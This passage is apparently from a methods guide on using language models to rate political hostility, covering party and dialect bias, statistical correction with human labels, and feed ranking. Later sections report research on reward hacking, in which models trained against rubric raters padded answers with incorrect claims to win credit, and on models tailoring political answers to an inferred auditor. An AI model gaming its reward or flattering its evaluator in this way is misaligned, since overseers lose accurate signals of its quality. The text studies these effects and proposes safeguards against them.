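An ordinary check against human coders would probably not raise any alarm. Across both parties, the model labels 92 percent of posts correctly, and its kappa with accurate coders is .75. The problem appears only when the team calculates the error rates for each party separately. It can then solve the equation for the true rate:

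> true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) / (sensitivity − false alarms)

For Party A this gives (.22 − .05) / (.90 − .05) = .20, and for Party B (.18 − .05) / (.70 − .05) = .20.

Correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting. If the team uses the average sensitivity of 80 percent for both parties, it estimates 22.7 percent for Party A and 17.3 percent for Party B, and the false gap grows from 4 points to 5.3.

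### Testing for bias by party

The simplest test is to swap the party name in a post and leave the rest unchanged. A team could take the complaint about the road repair bill, replace "Democrats" with "Republicans", and see whether the score changes. It should repeat this with many posts that make sense with either name, and count how many score higher with each. If 180 of 200 posts keep their score, 16 score higher with "Republicans" and 4 score higher with "Democrats", the model is 90 percent consistent, but a 16 to 4 split would be unlikely by chance (p is about .01).

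In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran a swap test to see whether models rate a statement differently when the party making it changes. They used 200 sentences about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had given to ten human coders in 2018. One sentence reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each rated every sentence's stance on immigration as positive, negative or neutral. Each model rated every sentence five times, once with no party named and once with each of four parties inserted after "We".

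Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party. The centre-left Social Democrats' name made it 6.7 points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party's name made "positive" 15.9 points less likely and "negative" 17.2 points more likely. The centre-right People's Party's name had a small negative effect, significant only in the regressions that adjusted for differences between sentences.

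The human coders reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party in the same directions as the models, but did not react to the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In comparable regressions, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the coders. Some of that difference may come from the models' consistency. If a party name is enough to change a borderline rating, a perfectly consistent rater will change it every time, while only some of a group of ten less consistent people will change theirs.

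A model can give consistent answers and still have this bias. The two Llama models gave nearly identical answers over ten runs (an alpha close to 1), but party names still affected their labels.

Some of this may not be bias. When the Freedom Party calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy", it probably means less immigration, so a rater should consider the party's name if the task is to judge what the party intends, and ignore it if the task is to judge the words alone. Similarly, "Great job, senator" is praise from a supporter but probably sarcasm from an opponent. The codebook has to specify whether to rate the intent or only the words before a swap test can show that the model got it wrong.

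**Removing party names.** If the codebook asks about words alone, the team could remove party names before rating, but the remaining text may still reveal the party. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for party information inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of .945, meaning it would rank a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. Politicians' tweets are probably easier to tell apart than those of ordinary users. The result also doesn't show that the model uses party information when it rates hostility, although changing that information inside the model did shift the text it wrote.

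A model can pass a swap test and still produce the false gap between Party A and Party B. Suppose it ignores party and catches 95 percent of open insults but only 45 percent of sarcastic ones. If nine in ten of Party A's hostile posts contain open insults, compared with half of Party B's, and the rest are sarcastic, the model will catch 90 percent of Party A's hostile posts but only 70 percent of Party B's. Swapping the party names won't change its ratings, because the error comes from how each party's supporters write. Only human labels on real posts from both parties' supporters would reveal it.

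Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, found that models' accuracy in classifying the stance of political texts varied significantly between datasets but was about the same across models and prompting methods. The models did worse when the target of a statement was less clear. If one party's supporters more often leave the target unnamed, a model may misread more of their posts without favouring either side.

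**The models' own politics.** Many studies ask models for political opinions, and most find that they lean left. In *IssueBench* (2025), the positions that models took when they helped with writing were closer to those of Democratic voters on 17 of 20 issues. A model with this lean won't necessarily rate Republican posts more harshly, because it may write in favour of a policy and still judge accurately how hostile the policy's opponents sound. The lean also depends on the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models shifted to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the one more popular with Democrats 75 percent of the time if the prompt gave no identity, and 19 percent of the time if the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.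 A rating prompt should therefore not reveal who the researchers are or what they hope to find.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) is closer to the problem because it used models as raters. Three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored three control texts, with positive numbers for the left and negative ones for the right. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges were chosen for their different politics, yet they gave the balanced text almost the same score. Either they all rate text as slightly further left than it is, or the text itself leaned slightly left, and one balanced text is not enough to tell which.

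This limits what a team can learn by comparing its model with others. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label political figures as democratic or authoritarian, then had three other models relabel a tenth of them. Agreement was strong (a kappa of about .80), and the disagreements did not favour either label. Checking whether disagreements favour one label is useful, but it can only reveal a bias that the other models don't share.

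### Dialect

Work on dialect began with classifiers that learned from human labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in African American English. Some of the bias came from the human raters. A phrase that sounds rude to an outsider can be an ordinary greeting between friends, and raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in.

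Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested language models up to GPT-4 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Using a matched guise design, they showed the models similar content in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speaker. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, although the prompts never mentioned race.

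GPT-4 is several generations old, and choosing a job for a speaker is a different task from rating a post for hostility, so neither study shows how a team's current model will rate posts. But the team can easily adapt the matched guise design to test it. Speakers of the dialect rewrite a set of standard English posts, other speakers confirm that the two versions of each post are equally hostile, and the model rates both. The team should also compare the model's error rates on real posts in the dialect and in standard English, because the rewritten posts may leave out the expressions that the model misrates.

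### Changes of model version

A new version of a model is in effect a new rater. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o labeled the same sentences with the same instructions, and the alpha between their labels averaged only .55. If a team switched from one to the other halfway through a project, many of its labels would change even if the prompt stayed the same.

A model update can change the bias without changing the overall rate. Suppose the old version catches 80 percent of animosity in both parties, with 5 percent false alarms, and measures 20 percent for each. The new version, from the two-party example, measures 22 percent for Party A and 18 percent for Party B. If both parties post equally often, the overall rate is still 20 percent, and someone who watches only that number will miss the change. On a graph by party, Party A will appear to become more hostile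 and Party B less, starting on the day of the update.

The team can check each new version of the model for bias by running it on a fixed set of human-labelled posts from every group and period, then comparing sensitivity and false alarms by group before using it. If the old version is still available, the team can also rate a few months of posts with both versions. If it isn't, the only safe way to continue a time series is to rerate the earlier posts with the new one.

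### Correcting an estimate with human labels

The correction formula requires the model's error rates, which the team can only estimate. If people label 200 random posts from Party B, about 40 will contain animosity. If the model catches 28 of those, its estimated sensitivity is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 55 to 82 percent. Even if the team knew the false alarm rate exactly, the corrected rate could range from 17 to 26 percent. A paper that reports only "20 percent" makes the result look far more precise than it is. Two newer methods estimate the correction and its uncertainty together.

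**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average over a large collection, then use a small labelled sample to measure how far off that average is:

> estimate = average model rating of all unlabelled posts − average of (model rating − human rating) in the labelled sample

Here is how it works for Party B, with 1 for animosity and 0 for none:

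1. The model rates 10,000 posts and flags 18 percent.
2. The team draws another 500 posts at random, and both people and the model rate them.
3. In a typical sample, people find animosity in 100 posts and the model flags 90. The average difference is −10/500, or −2 percentage points.
4. The corrected estimate is 18 − (−2), or 20 percent.

For Party A, the model flags 110 posts in the sample where people find 100, so the correction is 22 − 2. The method doesn't need to know why the model errs or even to calculate its sensitivity. The uncertainty comes from both sets of posts:

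> 95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's ratings / N)

where n is the number of labelled posts and N the number of unlabelled ones. In the example, this gives:

| Method | Party A | Party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings alone | 22 ± 0.8 | 18 ± 0.8 | 4 ± 1.1 |
| 500 human labels per party alone | 20 ± 3.5 | 20 ± 3.5 | 0 ± 5.0 |
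| Prediction-powered inference | 20 ± 2.3 | 20 ± 2.9 | 0 ± 3.7 |

The uncorrected result is wrong, even though it has the narrowest interval. The corrected intervals are narrower than those from human labels alone, and about as narrow as if people had labelled 1,170 of Party A's posts and 750 of Party B's. The gain is larger for Party A because the model makes fewer mistakes on that party's posts. But a true difference of 2 or 3 points between the parties would usually go undetected, however many posts the model rated.

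The method requires the labelled and unlabelled posts to come from the same population. Labels from last year can't correct this year's ratings if people now insult each other differently. The model also has to be independent of the labelled posts, so the team can't reuse posts it used to refine the prompt. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a version for teams that also need the labelled posts to train a classifier.

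Bad ratings can make the basic method less precise than human labels alone. If the model caught only 40 percent of the animosity and had 10 percent false alarms, the interval would be about ±4.0, compared with ±3.5 from the 500 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to set a weight on the model's ratings. Useless ratings get a weight near zero, so the result is roughly what the human labels alone would have given.

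**Design-based supervised learning.** Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed their method for regressions, such as a test of whether animosity depends on the writer's party, age and region. It has four steps:

1. The team chooses which posts people will label, using a known probability π for each post.
2. It divides all the posts into several groups. For each group, it trains a small statistical model on the labelled posts outside that group. This model predicts the human label from the language model's rating and other information, such as party.
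3. It gives every post a corrected value: prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction). R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't.
4. It runs the planned regression on the corrected values.

In the third step, an unlabelled post keeps its prediction. With 500 labels for 10,000 posts, π is .05, so each labelled post represents 20. If the prediction for a post is .7 and the coder finds no animosity, its corrected value is .7 + 20 × (0 − .7), or −13.3. If the coder does find animosity, the value is 6.7. These values can't be interpreted for a single post, but their average is correct. Suppose only 60 percent of the posts with a prediction of .7 really contain animosity. Their average corrected value will be .7 + .05 × 20 × (.6 − .7), or .6.

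A platform can't use the corrected values to rank a feed or decide whether to hide a post, because both methods correct estimates about a collection of posts and leave the individual ratings as biased as before. Egami and colleagues also assume that the whole collection is available when the team draws its sample, which is rarely true for a platform that rates new posts as they arrive.

The guarantee holds as long as π is known and above zero for every post, regardless of how good the ratings are. The team can therefore sample unevenly, which helps when an attitude is rare. For example, it could label half of the posts the model flagged as hostile and 2 percent of the rest. Each hostile post the coders find among the rest then counts as 50, so a handful can change the estimate a lot, and the interval will be wide.

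If π is zero for some posts, labelling other posts cannot correct the errors among them. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) describes a study that kept only comments with a Perspective toxicity score in the top tenth, then dropped people who had commented only once. A language model identified whom each of the remaining 62,598 comments attacked, and its answers overlapped well with human ones (a Jaccard index of .724, where 1 is complete overlap). The researchers chose these filters to study persistent hostility. But if Perspective gave one side's insults lower scores, that side would lose more comments at the first step, and human labels on the remaining comments could not reveal the imbalance. The overall index of .724 also doesn't show whether agreement was higher for attacks on one party than on the other.

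Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate ratings can give misleading results. In a simulation with ratings that were 90 percent accurate, the 95 percent confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They then tried their correction method on real tasks, using an older open model and 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation task, the model was right about 78 percent of the texts, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed the bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. Adding roughly 35 human labels would have reduced the error by the same amount. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57 percent of the time, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, which suggests that a poor model is safe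 to use with the correction but adds very little to the human labels.

### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected ratings lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, on topics including hate speech, political ideology and misinformation, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Labour and Conservative manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

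With GPT-4o, the best of the models, the results were:

- When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26 percent of the time.
- When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 percent of the time.
- In another 4 percent of those cases, they showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis and got an overall risk of 31 percent. The risk was about 50 percent for the smallest models. These figures don't measure the share of published findings that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true.

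Labels assigned completely at random missed 93 percent of the real differences, but they produced a false difference only 8 percent of the time, far less often than GPT-4o's labels did. One would expect this if many of GPT-4o's errors depend on the groups that the hypotheses compare. On several tasks, models also did worse than simulated raters that had the same F1 but made random errors.

None of the usual safeguards worked very well against wrong conclusions. Higher accuracy lowered the risk, but one task had a 50 percent risk despite an F1 of .93. High agreement among human coders didn't predict a lower risk, and passing Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Adding detail or examples to the prompt made almost no difference on average.

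The choice of prompt and model matters much more when researchers pick the combination that gives the result they want. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent. A reader who sees only the final combination can't tell how many others were tried first. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

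The study's numbers are hard to apply directly for several reasons. It counts a conclusion as changed even when the p-value only moves from .049 to .051, and errors were most common near the .05 threshold, though they also occurred far from it. The researchers dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. The newest models tested, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, came out in spring 2025, so the 31 percent figure may not hold for current models.

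Large differences are also more robust than small ones. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) rated American news programmes with GPT-4o, then repeated the work on 10,000 episodes with four other models, including Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-4-scout. All four supported its main conclusions, for instance that MSNBC and CNN spent more effort criticising Republican positions than affirming Democratic ones, while Fox News reinforced Republican positions more than it attacked Democratic ones. The findings are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o, although this check would not detect an error that all five models share.

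Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Mixing human and model labels without correction still produced false differences 30 to 38 percent of the time. Design-based supervised learning and a related method lowered that rate sharply, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false positive rate of about 10 percent. With 1,000 labels, using human labels alone was the best method overall, with a total risk of about 20 percent.

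That last result seems to conflict with Egami and colleagues, who found the correction at least as precise as human labels alone. The size of the collections may partly explain the difference. Many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets had a few thousand texts or fewer, so 1,000 labels could cover as much as 70 percent of one. A team with millions of posts has more to gain from a model, if the model is good. In either case, the team should report the result from its human labels alone beside the corrected one.

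### When the human labels are biased too

Every correction above assumes that the human labels are accurate. If coders overlook a quarter of Party B's animosity, both methods will return 15 percent for Party B and 20 percent for Party A, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error. Egami and colleagues list this dependence on accurate labels as a limitation. The Austrian coders rated identical sentences differently depending on the party, and the raters of African American English passed their misreadings on to the classifiers. Using such labels to correct a language model's ratings could make them more biased.

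Baumann and colleagues reply that researchers have decades of practice with human coding, and that deliberately manipulating it is slow and expensive. This is a fair answer about deliberate cheating, but it doesn't help with unnoticed bias. To address that bias, a team can use different raters and change how it analyses their ratings.

**Sample the raters deliberately.** Suppose supporters of each party find animosity in 26 percent of the posts that attack their own side, but in only 14 percent of those that attack the other side:

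| Raters | Posts attacking Party A | Posts attacking Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Party A supporters | 26% | 14% |
| Party B supporters | 14% | 26% |
| Panel with equal numbers | 20% | 20% |
| Panel with 70% Party A supporters | 22.4% | 17.6% |

The lopsided panel produces a false gap of almost 5 points, larger than the biased model's. A panel of university students or crowdworkers can easily be that lopsided. Recruiting equal numbers from each side removes the gap here, but it also defines animosity as the average of two partisan readings. If one side really is quicker to see animosity where there is none, the average will include its mistakes.

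Repeated runs of a model can't replace such a panel. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, at settings that maximized variation. Its answers varied 43 to 121 times less than those of people from 19 populations. The questionnaire collected the model's own answers rather than ratings of text, but the same problem applies to ratings because repeated runs all come from a single rater.

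The Rasch equation for hate speech already estimates each rater's severity. A team can add a term for the combination of the rater's party and the target's party, which would capture the 12-point gap in the table. If supporters of both parties rate some of the same posts, the equation will show how far apart the two groups are, but not which group is right. To look for a bias that both groups share, the team could remove the party names from the posts that some raters see.

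The team can run the whole correction twice, once with labels from each party's supporters, and publish both estimates. If Party A comes out as more hostile in both, readers don't have to trust one set of raters over the other. If the answer depends on which party's supporters did the labeling, averaging the two estimates would hide that dependence, which is the study's most important finding.

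## What happens when a system is optimised for the model's ratings

A corrected average is enough for a researcher who wants to know how hostile a party's posts are overall. But a platform that ranks a feed has to act on each post's score, and a company that trains a chatbot on the scores has to act on each reply's score.

How much the errors matter depends on how the scores are used. In a study, the scores describe posts without changing them. In a feed, the scores determine which posts people see, and the posts with the most extreme scores tend to have the largest errors. In training, a model writes a text, gets a score and adjusts so that its next texts score better. Over thousands of rounds, it can learn to write more of the kinds of text that the rater overrates.

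### From a rating to an objective

An objective function is the quantity an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise. For most social media feeds, it is predicted engagement, such as likes and clicks. Jia and colleagues coined the term "societal objective function" for their method of building a social-scientific construct into that objective. Their algorithm ranks posts by the model's ratings on the eight AAPA variables. They also propose the method for mental health and environmental sustainability, and for uses other than feeds, such as recommending news or prompting people to reconsider a post before publishing it.

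In their field experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved every post with at least four of the eight AAPA factors down the feed by this rule:

> places moved down = position × score × 10

A post in position 10 moved down 400 places if it had four factors and 800 if it had eight. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so in practice they would not have reached it in either case. Factors beyond the fourth made a difference only near the very top of the feed. The threshold of four mattered far more. A post in position 10 with three factors did not move, but one mistaken YES from the model could send it to position 410.

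Even so, this is a mild form of optimisation, because the system only sorted posts that already existed. The people who wrote them had no way of knowing that a few hundred strangers were seeing the posts lower down, so they had no reason to write differently.

### Why the highest scores contain the most error

Suppose a model's score for a post is the post's true level of animosity plus a random error. Both follow a normal distribution, the error is independent of the true level, and scores correlate with true levels at .75. The scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a post that scores 70, two standard deviations above average, the calculation goes like this:

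1. The correlation squared, .5625, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between posts. The other .4375 comes from error. The true levels therefore have a standard deviation of 7.5.
2. The expected true level of a post is 50 + .5625 × (score − 50), which gives 61.25 for this one.
3. That is 11.25 points above average, or 1.5 of the true levels' own standard deviations.
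4. The score is 20 points above average, so the remaining 8.75 points, or 44 percent of the excess, are error.

The model in this example has no bias against anyone. A post can score high because it is hostile or because the model happened to overrate it, and most very high scores result from both.

The .75 is only an illustration, taken from the rank correlation between GPT-4's totals and the coders' totals in Jia and colleagues' test. The 44 percent is not an estimate for any real feed. Human coders make errors too, so their ratings are not the true level, and the totals in that test bunched near the bottom of the scale instead of following a normal curve.

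The example does show why checking the model's ratings on ordinary posts overestimates their accuracy on the posts that a system selects. The correlation between score and true level is .75 across all posts, but only about .42 among the top-scoring tenth. A team that validated its prompt on a random sample could correctly report .75, even though the posts its feed demotes come from that top tenth.

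Random error makes selection less efficient but doesn't reverse its effect. In the example, a post that scores 80 has an expected true level of about 67, compared with 61 for a post that scores 70. A platform that raises its score cutoff therefore still finds posts that are more hostile on average, though the gain is only a little over half of what the scores suggest. Over-optimisation, where the score keeps improving while what it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse, requires a different kind of error.

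### Biases and adaptation

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the score that a model rater gives into three parts:

> score = true quality + bias + noise

The paper's examples of bias include favouring long answers and answers that flatter the user. It defines reward hacking as training that keeps pushing towards the bias instead of the quality. Noise gives a system little to learn from, because a text that gets a lucky score once probably won't get one again. A bias raises the score every time, so anything that adjusts to the scores will tend to move towards it.

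A bias does damage even when nobody adjusts. Suppose two groups write equally hostile posts, but the model adds five points to every post from one of them, perhaps because of their dialect. A platform demotes every post above a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Demoted in the correctly rated group | Demoted in the overrated group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
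| 80 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

A platform might raise the cut-off as a precaution, to interfere with fewer posts. As the cut-off rose, fewer people in both groups would lose reach, but a larger share of those who did would come from the overrated group.

On X, the model classified 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as AAPA, compared with 29 percent in Democrats' feeds. X may have shown Republicans more hostile posts in the months before the 2024 election. The model may also have overrated the kind of posts that Republicans see. Human ratings of posts from both sets of feeds could distinguish between these explanations, and a platform would need those ratings before applying the rule to everyone.

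**When authors change what they write.** Authors who notice that hostile posts lose reach can lower their scores by being less hostile, or by wording their hostility so that the rater doesn't detect it. The obvious way to disguise hostility is to be polite, since a calm proposal to ignore an election may get no score under a codebook that counts insults and strong feeling.

Suppose 90 of 100 hostile posts contain insults and the other 10 are polite, and the model catches 95 percent of the insulting posts but only 20 percent of the polite ones. It catches about 88 posts in all. If half of the insulting authors switch to polite wording, it catches about 54. Hostility would appear to have fallen by almost two fifths, although there are still 100 hostile posts. The team's validation figures were accurate for the original mix of posts, but that mix has changed.

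Adaptation could also be the best result a platform can hope for. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expect that if large platforms gave priority to constructive posts, journalists and politicians would change what they publish, and they cite earlier evidence of such shifts in response to algorithms. But their own experiment and the one by Piccardi and colleagues changed only what participants saw, so neither can show whether authors would change their views of the other party, how politely they write, or nothing at all.

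Some authors may even write text to mislead the model rather than to persuade readers. Jia and colleagues list such adversarial inputs among the risks of using a language model to rank a live feed.

### What happens to models trained on ratings

The clearest evidence of over-optimisation comes from training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The scoring system was often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

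In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared the learned reward used in training with the reward from a separate "gold" model, which stood in for the real goal. According to *RubricArmor*'s summary (2026), optimising for the learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the gold reward. The language models of that time are obsolete, but the same pattern has since appeared with prompted raters.

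*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A model rater decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some training runs used a weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

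At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training rater had just begun to credit. They added up the weights of those for which all three panel members rejected the credit.

| | Weak rater | Strong rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
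| New credits rejected by the whole panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |

By the end of training on medical questions, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the weak rater counted as new progress, even though an agreement of 83 percent would look respectable in many validation tables. The error rate before training did not predict this rejection rate, because training had changed the answers that the rater had to judge. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The panel's members are also models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

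Using the strong rater solved only part of the problem. Panel members preferred the answers of the medical model trained with this rater on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they compared them without a rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

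The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9 percent was on errors or faults it should avoid. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models similarly padding their answers to meet criteria about completeness.

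None of this training involved a psychological construct, so it applies to partisan animosity only by analogy. The analogy would be close if a company trained a chatbot to write political posts with low AAPA scores, because the codebook is also a list of features to look for. Training would reward the chatbot for avoiding name-calling and exclamation marks, but not for avoiding polite contempt. The analogy is looser for human authors, because they get only a vague idea of how a platform rated their posts and most of them have other reasons for writing. They would probably adapt more slowly and less completely.

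### What happens to feeds ranked by ratings

Two studies of feeds used models' ratings of psychological and social constructs, but only to choose among posts that people had already written.

Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Their sample of 9,386 people included a control group and five other groups, each with a different ranking system. Two systems used scores from Perspective API's classifiers for "bridging" qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved insulting or outraged posts down. A third added posts that GPT-4o classified as challenging political stereotypes, and a fourth favoured civic posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added articles from 95 news sources.

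Across the five systems combined, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1-degree change in the ten-day experiment on X, but that figure covered only warmth towards the other party. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

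The ratings worked in the intended direction, with no sign of the reversal that occurred in training. But the effect was very small. The largest estimate, 0.044 standard deviations, came from adding news, which relied on outside assessments of the news sources rather than a psychological rating of each post. The system that combined bridging scores with demoting insults had a similar effect, at 0.042 standard deviations.

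An index of people's experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The ratings did not cover these experiences, so a team that tracked only its target would have missed the decline.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let users choose which values their X feeds were optimised for. A language model rated posts for 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as achievement, caring and tradition. Participants moved sliders to set how much of each value they wanted, and the system reordered their feeds to match. They then had to tell the new feed from the original, which they would get right half the time by guessing.

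Participants who changed one slider recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed several did so 62 percent of the time. Optimising for a single rating can therefore produce a change that people notice, but changes are harder to recognise when a system optimises for several ratings at once. Recognition shows only that the model's ratings roughly match users' idea of a value. The study did not test whether a feed with more caring posts makes anyone more caring.

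### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to have people regularly rate new posts that the running system has scored, without seeing the scores. Some should be posts the system demoted, to find out how many of the demotions people agree with. Others should be posts it left alone, since polite hostility will end up among them.

Suppose the 100 hostile posts in the earlier example are part of a feed of 1,000, and the model flags no harmless posts. If people rated 200 of the unflagged posts, they would find about 3 hostile ones before the posters switched to polite wording and about 10 afterwards. That increase would be enough to make a team suspicious, but the team would need a few hundred more ratings to be sure.

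Human ratings are slow, so a second model can provide checks between rounds of human rating. It should come from another company, because models from the same family may share mistakes. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak rater wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the two made almost the same kinds of mistake. For instance, both often accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, or credited a claim that the answer only implied. The researchers interpret this as a general limit on how well models apply rubrics. However, both raters are OpenAI models, so some of the similarity may come from their shared origin.

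The second model should also get different instructions. The panel noticed the fall in overall quality only when it worked without the rubrics. For partisan animosity, a team could leave out the codebook and ask which of two posts would make a reader think worse of the other party.

Averaging several reward models is a common defence, according to *RubricArmor*, and it should help against errors that only one of them makes. But a system that optimises for the average will adapt to the errors they share, so at least one rater should stay out of the objective and only monitor the results. A monitoring model can still share misunderstandings with the models in the objective. In *Alexandria* (2025), which offers a library of values for reordering feeds, model judges picked out the value-ranked feed 71 percent of the time, so the reordering had a visible effect, but human readers might understand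 the values differently.

Measuring outcomes in people does not depend on any rater's opinion of the posts. If a platform wants less hostility between parties, it can keep a random group of users on the old ranking and survey both groups. This is the only safeguard here that can show whether the optimisation achieves its purpose, and it can also detect side effects such as a worse experience for users. The main drawback is the scale of the study, since Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people and several months to detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. The surveys would probably miss a gradual shift to politer hostility until long after the shift began. They also provide little evidence about whether the ratings are fair to the people whose posts move down.

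The last safeguard is to optimise less. In training, this can mean stopping early, but the training score doesn't show when to stop. With the weak rater, it was still at or near its highest point at the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so a team without an outside judge could use it to decide when to stop.

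*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the target harder to exploit by removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 percent on one test and 7 percent on another. The gains are modest, but the method adds almost no overhead. It can't add a criterion that the rubric never contained, so it would not help with the calm proposal to ignore an election.

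The equivalent for feeds would be a limit on how far one rating can move a post. A platform could replace the jump at four factors with a gradual penalty, capped at 20 or 30 places. A single mistaken YES would then deprive an author of some readers instead of nearly all of them. The platform would lose part of the benefit, because posts that people rightly consider hostile would also stay closer to the top.

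### Who chooses the construct

People would still have to choose what a feed should optimise for, even if the model's ratings were perfectly accurate. Jia and colleagues say that their method does not determine which values a platform encodes or who decides, and that bad actors could use it to spread harmful content. A government could write a codebook for "disrespect towards national institutions" as easily as political scientists wrote one for partisan animosity, and a model would probably apply both equally well.

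Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already embed values, because maximising engagement implies a judgement about what people should see, even if nobody intended one. An explicit goal can at least be measured and criticised. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found some evidence of embedded values in their participants' engagement-ranked feeds, where posts expressed personal values much more strongly than social ones (4.14 against 1.55 on a measure that gives more weight to posts near the top). The values expressed most strongly were pleasure and novelty.

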